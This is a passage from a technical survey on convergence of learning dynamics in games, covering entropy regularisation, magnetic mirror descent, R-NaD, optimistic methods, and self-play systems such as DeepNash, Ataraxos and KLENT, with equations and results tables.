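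*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies a version of the rule that uses random sampling, again in games with an equilibrium that uses every action. Once the players leave a region where all action probabilities stay above a fixed positive level, their expected return time is infinite.

### Why the average policy is hard to use

The average of the players' policies behaves much better. Adding up the updates for x over T steps shows that

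average of q = 1/2 + (x_T − x_0)/(4ηT),

so the average approaches one half as long as the log-odds grow more slowly than the number of steps. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras prove that this happens for gradient descent in games with two actions per player. The distance grows by a constant amount per circle, but each circle takes longer in proportion to the distance. The distance therefore grows only like √T, and the averages converge to the exact equilibrium. For multiplicative weights with a constant step, Cheung notes that the known guarantee in larger games only brings the average within an error proportional to the step size.

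If a policy is a short list of probabilities, a program can easily keep a running average of it. A neural network's policy is determined by its weights, and averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their policies. Take a policy with a single weight, the log-odds of heads. If the weight is 4 at one time and −2 at another, the probabilities of heads are 98% and 12%, which average 55%. The average weight is 1, which gives a probability of 73%.

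Averaging the policies correctly requires storing many old networks and picking one at random before each game, or training another network to imitate the mixture. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2025) describes the storage and computation as a serious obstacle for language models. An average also adapts slowly if the payoffs change, because it still includes policies learned under the old ones. For these reasons, researchers look for last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself approaches the solution.

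### A fixed pull towards a reference policy

Magnetic mirror descent achieves this with a constant pull towards a reference policy ρ. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, let each player choose the next policy by maximising

Σ π_new(a) q(a) − τ KL(π_new‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π_new‖π),

where q(a) is the current value of action a, π is the current policy and τ is the temperature, which they write as α. The solution is

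π_new(a) proportional to [π(a) ρ(a)^(ητ) exp(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

If the policy stops changing, π_new equals π, and the formula reduces to π(a) proportional to ρ(a) exp(q(a)/τ). The policy can therefore stop changing only at a softmax response, whatever the step size. When ρ is uniform and both players' policies stop changing, the players are in the ordinary soft equilibrium.

Each step also multiplies the influence of every earlier payoff by the exponent 1/(1+ητ), which shrinks it, whereas multiplicative weights gives all past payoffs equal weight.

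With a uniform ρ in matching pennies, the update divides both log-odds by 1 + ητ after the usual step. Near the equilibrium, each step now multiplies the distance by

√(1 + η²)/(1 + ητ).

At η = τ = 0.1 this factor is 0.995, so the distance halves about every 139 steps. Without the pull, it would double in that time. At η = 0.3 and τ = 0.1 the factor is 1.014, and the regularised players also spiral outwards. The pull strengthens with distance, so they don't reach the boundary but end up in a loop, with each player's probability of heads swinging between roughly 13% and 87%. At τ = 0.1, the update converges near the centre only if η is below about 0.2.

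Let L be the largest payoff in absolute value. The general theorem shows that if the step size η is at most τ/L², the KL divergence from the soft equilibrium to the current policies shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ at every step. This exponential decrease is called linear convergence.

In a zero-sum game, the payoffs move the players around the equilibrium but not toward it, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The penalty pulls them inward by an amount proportional to ητ per step. Overshooting from a finite step pushes them outward by an amount of order η²L², so the net movement is inward when η is small compared with τ/L². In matching pennies L is 1, so the theorem allows steps up to 0.1 at τ = 0.1, about half the true limit near the centre. At that step size, the KL divergence near the centre shrinks by a factor of 1.01 per step, which is exactly the rate the theorem guarantees.

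Sokota and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall on four payoff tables taken from Diplomacy, three of them with dozens of actions per player, and on small sequential games such as Kuhn poker. For sequential games, the proof requires the players to store probabilities of whole sequences of moves. A neural network normally chooses one action at a time. When the researchers applied the update separately at each decision, it converged to the agent QRE in every game they tried, but they did not prove that it always does.

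The pull also helps when payoffs are noisy. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compares two games in which each player chooses a number and follows its payoff gradient under constant random disturbances. In the first, one player loses the product of the two numbers and the other gains it. The average squared distance from the equilibrium grows without limit. In the second, each player's payoff is half the square of the other's number minus half the square of its own, and the average squared distance settles at σ², where σ is the size of the noise. The second game's payoffs curve downward in each player's own number. An entropy bonus similarly makes each player's payoff in a zero-sum matrix game curve downward in that player's own strategy. With constant steps, the bonus keeps a noisy learner near the soft equilibrium, but the learner doesn't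 come to rest there.

### Responding to the opponent's next policy

The outward spiral arises because each player responds to the policy its opponent is about to leave. If both could respond to each other's next policy, the factor without regularisation in matching pennies would be 1/√(1 + η²), and the players would spiral inwards. Cen and colleagues begin with this impossible rule and approximate it by prediction. Their predictive update works as follows:

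1. Starting from the current policies, each player computes a predicted policy proportional to π(a)^(1−ητ) exp(ηq(a)), with q based on the opponent's current policy.
2. Each player goes back to its current policy and takes the step again, with q now based on the opponent's predicted policy.

Optimistic multiplicative weights, the other method, reuses the previous prediction's payoffs in step 1, so it evaluates payoffs once per round instead of twice. Both methods are called extragradient methods because they take an extra trial step before the real one.

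In both extragradient methods, the KL divergence from the soft equilibrium after t steps is at most (1 − ητ)^t times its starting value. The step size η can be as large as 1/(τ + 2L) for the predictive update and about half that for the optimistic one. These limits hardly change as the temperature τ falls, while the limit for magnetic mirror descent falls in proportion to τ. The number of steps needed therefore grows like L/τ for the extragradient methods and like L²/τ² for magnetic mirror descent.

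In matching pennies, magnetic mirror descent at its best step size takes about 139 steps to halve the distance to the soft equilibrium at τ = 0.1 and about 13,900 at τ = 0.01. For the same two values of τ, the guarantee for the predictive update implies at most about 29 and 280 steps near the centre. However, magnetic mirror descent needs only one simple update per step, and its theorem covers any reference policy that gives every action some probability.

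In matching pennies, the predictive update converges much faster than its guarantee. At the largest permitted step size, it halves the distance to equilibrium in about five steps at τ = 0.1 and about seven with no entropy, so the speed in this game comes almost entirely from prediction. The benefit of entropy is a convergence rate that holds for every zero-sum matrix game with payoffs of a given size, whether or not the Nash equilibrium is unique, and that barely depends on the number of actions.

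### General-sum and cooperative games

These proofs assume that one player's gain is the other's loss, or that the game satisfies a similar condition called monotonicity. When neither condition holds, payoffs can push players away from a soft equilibrium, and the game may have several. Chicken has three soft equilibria when τ is below 1/2, so no method can guarantee convergence to the same one from every starting point.

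One solution is to add so much entropy that the payoffs hardly matter. In *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) study the single-step update π(a)^(1−ητ) exp(ηq(a)), which is magnetic mirror descent with a uniform reference policy and a rescaled step. With payoffs between 0 and 1, they prove linear convergence in any finite game if the entropy weight τ is more than twice the total number of actions across all players.

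For two players with two actions each, τ must exceed 8. At that temperature, a player who can earn 1 from one action and 0 from the other chooses the better one only 53% of the time. Sun and colleagues accept that this rules out approximating a Nash equilibrium. The condition is also far from necessary. If Chicken's payoffs are divided by 4 to fit the range, its soft equilibrium is unique above τ = 1/8. In the researchers' random three-player games, learning failed with little or no entropy but converged, less steadily, at some temperatures below the theorem's threshold.

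Cooperative games allow lower temperatures because all the agents share one reward. If the agents take turns improving their policies, no turn can lower their shared objective, which is the expected reward plus τ times the sum of their entropies. This isn't guaranteed when they change simultaneously. For example, two agents who want to match each other's choice may both switch at once and still not match.

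*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to extend soft actor-critic to teams. In heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic, or HASAC, a shared critic estimates the value of joint actions. The agents then update their policies one at a time in random order, each accounting for the updates already made. The paper proves that, with exact values and finitely many actions, the objective never falls and the policies converge to a soft equilibrium at any positive temperature.

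The guarantee doesn't determine which soft equilibrium learning reaches. The paper also states that one round of turns produces the best joint policy, but this can't hold in general, because two agents who almost always choose a mediocre joint option may have no reason to switch alone.

The paper illustrates this with a small example, and the theorem covers all of its outcomes. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and if their choices match, they receive a reward of 5, 10 or 20, respectively. Both start by choosing A 60% of the time. Two methods without the maximum-entropy objective settled on A, while HASAC at a suitable temperature reached C. When the temperature was too low, HASAC also ended at a worse equilibrium, and when it was too high, the agents acted too randomly to benefit from the rewards.

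HASAC had the best results on 31 of 35 tasks, including robot control, football and StarCraft. Unlike several competing methods, it also reuses stored experience, so these results don't isolate the effect of entropy. In a more direct comparison on one simulated robot task, a version with deterministic policies and fixed exploration noise instead of the entropy bonus scored lower and varied more between runs.

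### Reaching a Nash equilibrium without regularisation

Entropy isn't always necessary, since prediction alone stops the spiral in matching pennies. Without entropy, optimistic multiplicative weights is ordinary multiplicative weights with the latest payoff counted twice. At η = 0.1 in matching pennies, it multiplies the distance to equilibrium by about 0.995 per step, the same factor as magnetic mirror descent at τ = 0.1. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that the current policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique Nash equilibrium, but they gave no rate.

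Chen and colleagues study preference games, where each action is a possible response to a prompt, and its payoff against another response is the probability that people prefer it, minus one half. They assume that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, rather than that the equilibrium is unique. If η is also less than 1/(2L), the KL divergence shrinks by a constant factor per step after an initial period of oscillation, which they call the burn-in.

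If the policy starts out uniform, the method also selects the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium, without using a temperature. Throughout learning, the equilibrium closest to the current policy in KL divergence stays the same, so the policy can converge only to that one. The equilibrium closest to the uniform policy is the one with the most entropy.

Convergence is linear, but the constants in the bounds can be very unfavourable. Let ε be the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium. The convergence rate contains a factor of ε³, and the bound on the burn-in contains a factor of 1/ε⁶. If 100 responses are equally likely, 1/ε⁶ is a trillion. The previous bound, which also required a unique equilibrium, contained a factor of 100⁴⁰⁰ in the same case. These are upper limits, and actual runs can be much faster.

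The assumption of full support is a larger restriction. It fails if even one response loses to every other response, because such a response has zero probability in every equilibrium. More generally, no convergence rate for optimistic multiplicative weights can hold across all zero-sum games, because its current policy can take arbitrarily long to approach equilibrium. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) cite a proof of this in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, and Chen and colleagues add that it can happen with only two actions.

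Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory, converges without either entropy or prediction. Let g(a) be the amount by which action a's payoff exceeds the policy's average, or zero if it falls short. The probability of each action changes at the rate

g(a) − π(a) Σ g(b).

Multiplicative weights raises an action's probability in proportion to its current value, so an action with a probability near zero recovers slowly. Here, a low probability doesn't slow the growth of an action with a high payoff. In matching pennies this bends the loop inwards, but the effect weakens near the equilibrium, so each halving of the distance to it takes about twice as long as the one before.

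Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, turn the model into a learning algorithm with shrinking step sizes. They prove that half the sum of the squared gains g(a) falls at least as fast as t^(−2/3). This guarantees only that the gains fall like t^(−1/3), so reducing them tenfold may take a thousand times as many steps.

The bound also includes an error term that is roughly proportional to the noise and doesn't vanish as the steps shrink. At an equilibrium, no action earns more than the average payoff, but noise makes some actions appear to, and the update raises their probabilities. On average this makes rare actions more likely, so the noise has an effect similar to an unintended entropy bonus.

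Zhang and Stella prefer their method mainly because it has no temperature or reference policy to tune. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with continuously changing payoffs, their method stayed closer to the moving equilibrium than regularised learning, which oscillated widely. They also note that optimistic methods usually assume exact payoffs and can perform worse when payoffs are noisy.

Cai and colleagues take another route and make each player play its own average. A standard learning rule runs in the background and produces policies π₁, π₂ and so on, but at round t the player uses the average of the first t. The background rule needs to know how each action would do against the opponent's latest background policy, which nobody has played. If payoffs are linear in the opponents' joint strategy, the player can work this out from two consecutive rounds:

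payoff against the latest policy = t × (payoff at round t) − (t − 1) × (payoff at round t − 1).

For example, if heads earns 0.08 in round 9 and 0.10 in round 10, it would earn 10 × 0.10 − 9 × 0.08 = 0.28 against the opponent's tenth background policy. If the background algorithm is optimistic multiplicative weights, exploitability after T rounds is of order (log d)/T, where d is the largest number of actions. This holds at every round, whether or not the equilibrium is unique.

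The subtraction multiplies any error in the observed payoffs by about t, so the method is sensitive to noise. When players see only the payoff of the action they took, Cai and colleagues add an estimation procedure, and the guaranteed rate drops to about T^(−1/5). That improves on earlier results, but reducing the error tenfold can take 100,000 times as many rounds. The method also doesn't remove the difficulty with neural networks, because the policy it plays is still an average, which a network would have to represent.

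The table compares the guarantees for two-player zero-sum matrix games.

| Method | Converges to | Main conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent, fixed τ (Sokota and colleagues) | Soft equilibrium | Exact payoffs, η ≤ τ/L² | KL divergence falls by a factor of 1 + ητ per step |
| Predictive update with entropy (Cen and colleagues) | Soft equilibrium | Exact payoffs, η ≤ 1/(τ + 2L) | KL divergence bounded by (1 − ητ)^t times its initial value |
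| Optimistic multiplicative weights, no entropy (Chen and colleagues) | Nash equilibrium | Exact payoffs, preference game, some equilibrium uses every action | Linear after a burn-in, with constants that depend on the game |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash (Zhang and Stella) | Nash equilibrium, or near it with noise | Shrinking steps | Squared gains fall like t^(−2/3), down to a level set by the noise |
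| Playing the average (Cai and colleagues) | Nash equilibrium | Exact payoffs, linear in the opponents' strategy | Exploitability of order log d/T |

Regularised methods can also get close to a Nash equilibrium if τ is small. With the right temperature, the extragradient methods of Cen and colleagues reach an exploitability of ε in about L/ε steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, which nearly matches the last row. But the engineer has to choose τ in advance for a target accuracy, and further training at that temperature doesn't remove the remaining bias. According to Cai and colleagues, lowering the temperature gradually gives a guarantee at every step, but the best proven rate is then only about T^(−1/4).

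Sokota and colleagues tried two variants of magnetic mirror descent, one that lowers the temperature and one in which the reference policy trails behind the learner. Both approached a Nash equilibrium in small games, but the researchers had no proof that either converges. In September 2026, *NashDreamer*, which uses magnetic mirror descent to train agents for games with hidden information, still reported no known convergence results for these variants.

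## How do self-play systems get from a soft equilibrium to strong play?

With a fixed temperature and a fixed reference policy, training ends at a soft equilibrium, and more training doesn't make it harder to exploit. In the earlier zero-sum game, where the row player receives 2 or 1 when both players choose the same action and −1 otherwise, opponents who know the soft equilibrium policies at τ = 1 can gain 0.195 in total. To remove this bias, engineers can either lower the temperature during training or keep it fixed and move the reference policy.

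### Lowering the temperature or moving the reference policy

A low enough temperature makes the exploitability as small as desired, but the convergence theorem for magnetic mirror descent then requires smaller updates. A natural schedule therefore starts with a high temperature and large updates, then reduces both during training. There is no proof that magnetic mirror descent converges to a Nash equilibrium under this schedule, although such proofs exist for some other regularised methods.

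Regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, moves the reference policy instead. Julien Perolat and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, developed it in 2021 and 2022. It works in rounds:

1. Choose a reference policy ρ for each player, such as the uniform one.
2. Transform the rewards. Whenever a player takes action a, subtract τ log(π(a)/ρ(a)) from its reward and add the same amount to the opponent's.
3. Train both players on the transformed game until their policies stop changing.
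4. Make these policies the new reference policies and return to step 2.

On average, the amount in step 2 is τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so it penalizes each player for departing from that policy. Adding the same amount to the opponent's reward keeps the game zero-sum.

A short calculation for one-shot games shows why the rounds lead to a Nash equilibrium. Let π be the solution of one round and π* any Nash equilibrium. By the softmax formula, log(πᵢ(a)/ρᵢ(a)) equals uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ)/τ minus a constant. Averaging this over π*ᵢ and over πᵢ and subtracting gives

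KL(π*ᵢ‖πᵢ) = KL(π*ᵢ‖ρᵢ) − KL(πᵢ‖ρᵢ) − (uᵢ(π*ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π))/τ.

Now add the equations for the two players. Their payoffs under π cancel because the game is zero-sum. Each Nash strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game, so the two payoffs from switching to π* add up to at least zero. Summed over the players, therefore,

KL(π*‖π) ≤ KL(π*‖ρ) − KL(π‖ρ).

Every round brings the policies closer to every Nash equilibrium, by at least the divergence between the new policies and the old ones. If a round changes nothing, each player's actions all have the same expected payoff, so the players are already at a Nash equilibrium.

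The table shows each round's solution for the example game at τ = 1, starting from uniform reference policies. Here p and q are the probabilities of the row and column players' first actions, and both are 0.4 at the Nash equilibrium.

| Round | p | q | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.035 |
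| 10 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.004 |

With a fixed uniform reference policy, getting a similar result would require a temperature of about 0.01. A higher temperature makes each round easier to solve but moves the policy less toward the equilibrium. Near this game's equilibrium, each round multiplies the remaining distance in log-odds by 0.64 at τ = 1 and by 0.97 at τ = 5.

The reference policy also has to lag behind the learner's policy. If it were reset to the current policy after every small update, the penalty would only limit the step size, and the players' policies would spiral away from the equilibrium, as they do under multiplicative weights.

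R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, as *NashDreamer* notes, but the guarantee assumes exact learning dynamics, which neural networks only approximate.

### DeepNash

DeepMind used R-NaD in 2022 to train DeepNash for Stratego, a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. The search methods that had worked in poker need more computation as hidden information grows.

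DeepNash could not solve each round exactly, so it relied on approximations, which *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) describes. It used a moving average of the network's weights as an approximate solution to each round, and it shifted gradually from the old reference policy to the new one by mixing the two in changing proportions.

DeepMind reported that DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs. Against people on Gravon, an online games site, it won 42 of 50 games in April 2022. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that these opponents were far below the top level. Most players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know that they faced a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for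 a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues make these points about a rival to their own Stratego program, Ataraxos. Ataraxos keeps its reference policies fixed and lowers the weight on them. It uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to choose the moves, and both learn only from self-play.

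Training penalises the move network's KL divergence from a reference policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. Stratego's Scouts can cross many squares at once, so a uniform distribution over all moves would favour them because they have more options. Choosing the piece first avoids this form of the problem with duplicated actions.

The weight on this penalty is 0.05/t^0.3 at training iteration t, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. It falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over about 42,000 iterations. The learning rate stays at 10⁻⁴ for about the first 2,300 iterations, then shrinks to a twentieth of that by about iteration 35,000. A separate penalty on departures from the policy that generated the data also limits each update.

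The setup network's entropy bonus falls in the same way, but with twice the weight. This bonus includes the entropy of the pieces still to be placed, whereas the move network's penalty covers only the current move. The trained setup network still varies its arrangements a great deal. For example, it surrounds the flag with bombs in about two-thirds of games.

Sokota and colleagues compare the regularisation penalty to an energy reserve. When they lowered the penalty too slowly, the program's play remained underdeveloped. When they lowered it too fast, the program improved quickly, but its entropy collapsed, which left it less able to learn and often easy to exploit. In a test with three random seeds, the schedules for the penalty and the learning rate each made a material difference, although the researchers didn't retune the other settings after removing either schedule.

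During a real game, Ataraxos also searches before every move. A third network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces and generates possible arrangements. The program tries every legal move against these arrangements in about 1,000 simulations, each 40 moves long, and averages the value estimates at the end to get q(a). It then applies one magnetic mirror descent update to the current position only:

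π(a) proportional to [exp(q(a)) ρ(a)^0.002 π_net(a)^0.02]^(1/0.022),

where π_net is the move network's policy. If one move's value is higher than another's by 0.022, or about one percentage point in the chance of winning, the value term multiplies the odds in its favour by e.

Search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. Without the pull towards the network's policy, the rating fell to 1733 because the search exploited quirks of the network that other opponents don't share. Dropping the uniform-style reference policy from the search gave 2174, but the margins of error overlap, so it is uncertain whether the reference policy helps at this stage.

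In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him and was paid extra for each win and draw, so he could look for weaknesses and had an incentive to exploit them. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. A program trained specifically to beat Ataraxos would be a harder test of its exploitability than these games.

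The researchers also applied the method to other games. In Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, the networks without search won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. The closest was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search, the program beat him 31 to 14, with 5 draws. Versions for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third, also set records, although the convergence theory for two-player zero-sum games covers neither.

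| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | Reference policy changes in rounds | Fixed reference policies, falling weight |
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | 50 billion |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| World championship demonstrations | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Sokota and colleagues reported these figures, and they based DeepNash's cost partly on one developer's memory of how long training took. They asked for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

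The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lowering the temperature, because Ataraxos also had newer chips, a simulator that processes millions of positions a second, and search. It also trained only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, which made each iteration about 2.5 times as fast and improved learning per game.

### Generic policy gradients against specialised methods

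Apart from its schedules and its reference policy, the training of Ataraxos is close to PPO, the general-purpose method described earlier. For years, researchers had assumed that such methods fail in games with hidden information, and had built neural versions of three algorithms from game theory:

- Fictitious play repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all earlier policies.
- Double oracle is the basis of PSRO, the population method discussed earlier.
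- Counterfactual regret minimisation shifts each decision towards actions that would have done better in the past, and its average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared one neural version of each (NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER) with R-NaD and three generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent). The five test games were a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on small boards where players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million distinct situations in which a player may have to act, few enough for the researchers' software to compute exploitability exactly in under two minutes.

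For each method and game, the researchers tried 50 random configurations with three seeds each, then ran the best five again with ten new seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs. None of the four specialised methods outperformed the generic ones. ESCHER did badly everywhere and PSRO almost everywhere, while NFSP and R-NaD matched the generic methods in a few cases but usually did worse. The three generic methods performed about equally well, and direct matches between the trained policies gave similar results.

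The researchers had predicted this outcome, and some of them had helped develop magnetic mirror descent, so they published their full tuning procedure and invited scrutiny. They also acknowledged that four of the five games are similar and that newer variants of the losing methods might do better. Each run lasted only 10 million steps, and preliminary tests suggested that every method would have kept improving with more. Short runs may especially disadvantage R-NaD, which needs several rounds to remove its bias.

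The result also applies only to neural networks trained from samples. A version of counterfactual regret minimisation that stores a separate policy for every situation reduced exploitability in one tic-tac-toe game to about 0.0004 in 512 iterations. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their implementation of magnetic mirror descent on the same game, its approximate exploitability was about 0.14 after 10 million steps.

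The policy gradients succeeded partly because of entropy. Average exploitability was lowest at entropy weights between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas PPO's defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Earlier comparisons may therefore have run PPO with too little entropy. The researchers drew each setting independently, so other settings are unlikely to explain the pattern.

The entropy weights tested ranged from about 0.006 to 0.4. Every policy-gradient run therefore used some entropy regularisation, and we can't tell from the study how much worse the methods would have done without it. Entropy also can't explain the whole ranking, since R-NaD is regularised too. The winning methods kept their entropy weights constant during training, so even their targets were soft equilibria. At this training length, slow learning seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the bias of the target.

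### A reference policy that follows the learner

A uniform reference policy also pulls play towards actions that no sensible player would take. Maidment and colleagues built games that make this problem severe. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a player has to walk across a 5 × 5 grid to the square for its chosen move, and forfeits if it isn't on one of the three move squares after four steps. Each of these squares is four steps from the start, so at most 18 of the 625 possible sequences of steps reach one. The uniform reference policy favours walking at random, which leads to a forfeit at least 97% of the time.

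Lowering the entropy weight doesn't solve this problem easily. The player keeps forfeiting while the weight is high, and once the weight is low enough for the player to stop forfeiting, little regularisation remains to keep the player mixing rock, paper and scissors. In the runs the paper plots, the policy settled on playing one move almost every time.

EMAgnet, their method, adds the penalty KL(ρ‖π) to PPO and lets ρ follow the learner. If w stands for the learner's network weights and w_ρ for those of the reference policy, each update sets

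w_ρ ← (1 − c) w_ρ + c w,

with a small constant c. The reference policy gradually forgets useless actions but still includes those that the learner used recently as it cycled. The penalty has its arguments in the same order as AlphaZero's, so it becomes very large if the learner drops an action that ρ still takes. Averaging weights doesn't average the policies exactly, but here the average only has to be a reasonable target.

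The table shows exploitability after training for two of the three base games, averaged over 24 seeds. Goofspiel is a bidding game, played here with four cards. Each figure is the average of what the two players gain by best responding, so it would be twice as large on the scale used in the R-NaD example.

| Game | Falling entropy bonus, linear | Falling entropy bonus, power law | EMAgnet, current policy | EMAgnet, reference policy |
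|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| With a forfeit action | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| With grid walking | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| With a forfeit action | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| With grid walking | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

Results for Kuhn poker were similar to those for Goofspiel, but with smaller gaps. In all nine games except plain biased rock-paper-scissors, at least one of the two EMAgnet policies had the lowest exploitability by a statistically significant margin.

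EMAgnet's lead is partly due to averaging. The researchers tested an averaged policy only for EMAgnet, although the policy of an agent trained with an entropy bonus can be averaged too. EMAgnet's lead shrinks when only current policies are compared, and in rock-paper-scissors with a forfeit action the margins of error overlap. EMAgnet could also keep a small entropy bonus of its own, so the experiment compares a mostly moving target with a fixed one. The games are very small, and the method has no convergence proof.

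*NashDreamer* also compares a moving reference policy, in R-NaD, with a fixed one, in magnetic mirror descent. It tests each method with and without a learned model of the game. The system learns this model from real play and then trains the players partly on games simulated with it. The table shows how much trained opponents could gain in total after 30,000 training batches. The true figures may be higher, because the opponents may not have found the best response.

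| | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Magnetic mirror descent with learned model | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| R-NaD | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| R-NaD with learned model | 0.17 | 1.17 |

R-NaD did much better in Goofspiel, while magnetic mirror descent did better in Battleship, most clearly with the learned model. Magnetic mirror descent used the same settings in every game, so a lack of tuning may explain some of its deficit in Goofspiel. R-NaD's convergence guarantee was evidently not enough to make it better in both games at this length of training.

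The learned model mainly reduces the amount of real play needed. In phantom tic-tac-toe, R-NaD with the model needed about a quarter as many real moves to reach the exploitability that R-NaD without it had at the end of training. In Leduc poker, a small card game, the default version made results worse because the model never learned how the cards are dealt.

### Keeping the temperature fixed

If the temperature is low enough from the start, the bias it introduces may not matter in practice. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa et al., 2026) takes this approach for board games without hidden information. Its method, KLENT, uses magnetic mirror descent's update with a uniform reference policy and trains a network to match the result. The temperature, which weights entropy, stays fixed at τ = 0.03, and the weight of the step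 penalty at κ = 0.1. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so at the soft equilibrium a move whose value is 0.1 below the best gets about 4% of the best move's probability.

For zero-sum matrix games, Ota and colleagues prove that players who start close enough to the soft equilibrium converge to it if

τ(τ + 2κ) > S²/4,

where S, the spectral norm, measures the size of the payoff matrix and equals 2 for matching pennies. At τ = 0.1, this allows step sizes 1/κ up to about 0.2 in matching pennies, which is the exact limit found earlier. In their experiments with κ = 1, the players converged at τ = 0.5 and kept oscillating at τ = 0.3, as the condition predicts. They also prove that in turn-based games of limited length, KLENT converges to the soft equilibrium, because the values settle at the end of the game first and then at earlier and earlier positions.

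KLENT trains without tree search. Across five games, including 9 × 9 Go and Hex, it reached an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents after 75 million simulated positions. Gumbel AlphaZero, the best competing method, needed 300 million. With tree search added to every program at test time, KLENT won 77% of its games on average, compared with 54% for Gumbel AlphaZero and 32% for AlphaZero. Its lead was largest in Go and Hex, which have many legal moves and so take more computation to search. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, Gumbel AlphaZero was slightly ahead.

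Removing the entropy bonus reduced performance in all five games. In Animal Shogi, the win rate without the bonus rose to 75%, then declined as the policy became almost deterministic. A perfect player of such games never needs to randomise, so the bonus must have helped by changing how the program learns, perhaps by keeping it from practising against too narrow a range of play. Removing the step penalty or changing how KLENT estimates values also reduced performance, so KLENT's efficiency has several causes.

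*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compares PPO agents trained with and without an entropy bonus, a comparison Rudolph and colleagues did not include. It uses a different kind of game, a card game in which four players race to empty their hands. The table shows how often agents with different entropy weights won against three copies of a rule-based opponent. An agent as strong as its opponents would win 25% of the time.

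| Entropy weight | Random opponents | Greedy opponents | "Smart" opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.10 | 87.0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

Without the bonus, the agent often gave one action a probability above 90%, even when the choice was unclear. The middle setting did best against all three opponents. Each percentage comes from 1,000 games, so chance in the evaluation is unlikely to explain a six-point gap. But Patwa trained only one agent per setting, and another run with the same setting might have produced a different result. The opponents also never adapt, so the results are only weak evidence about exploitability.

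### The Generals.io agent

Self-play can produce superhuman agents with little regularisation. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained such an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map. They used what they call plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four GPUs, with no human games, no population of past opponents and no reward except for winning or losing.

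The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder for two-player games. It beat one of the two highest-rated human players 189 games to 67 and the other 32 to 18. It won 82% of its 1,069 rated games against humans in that period.

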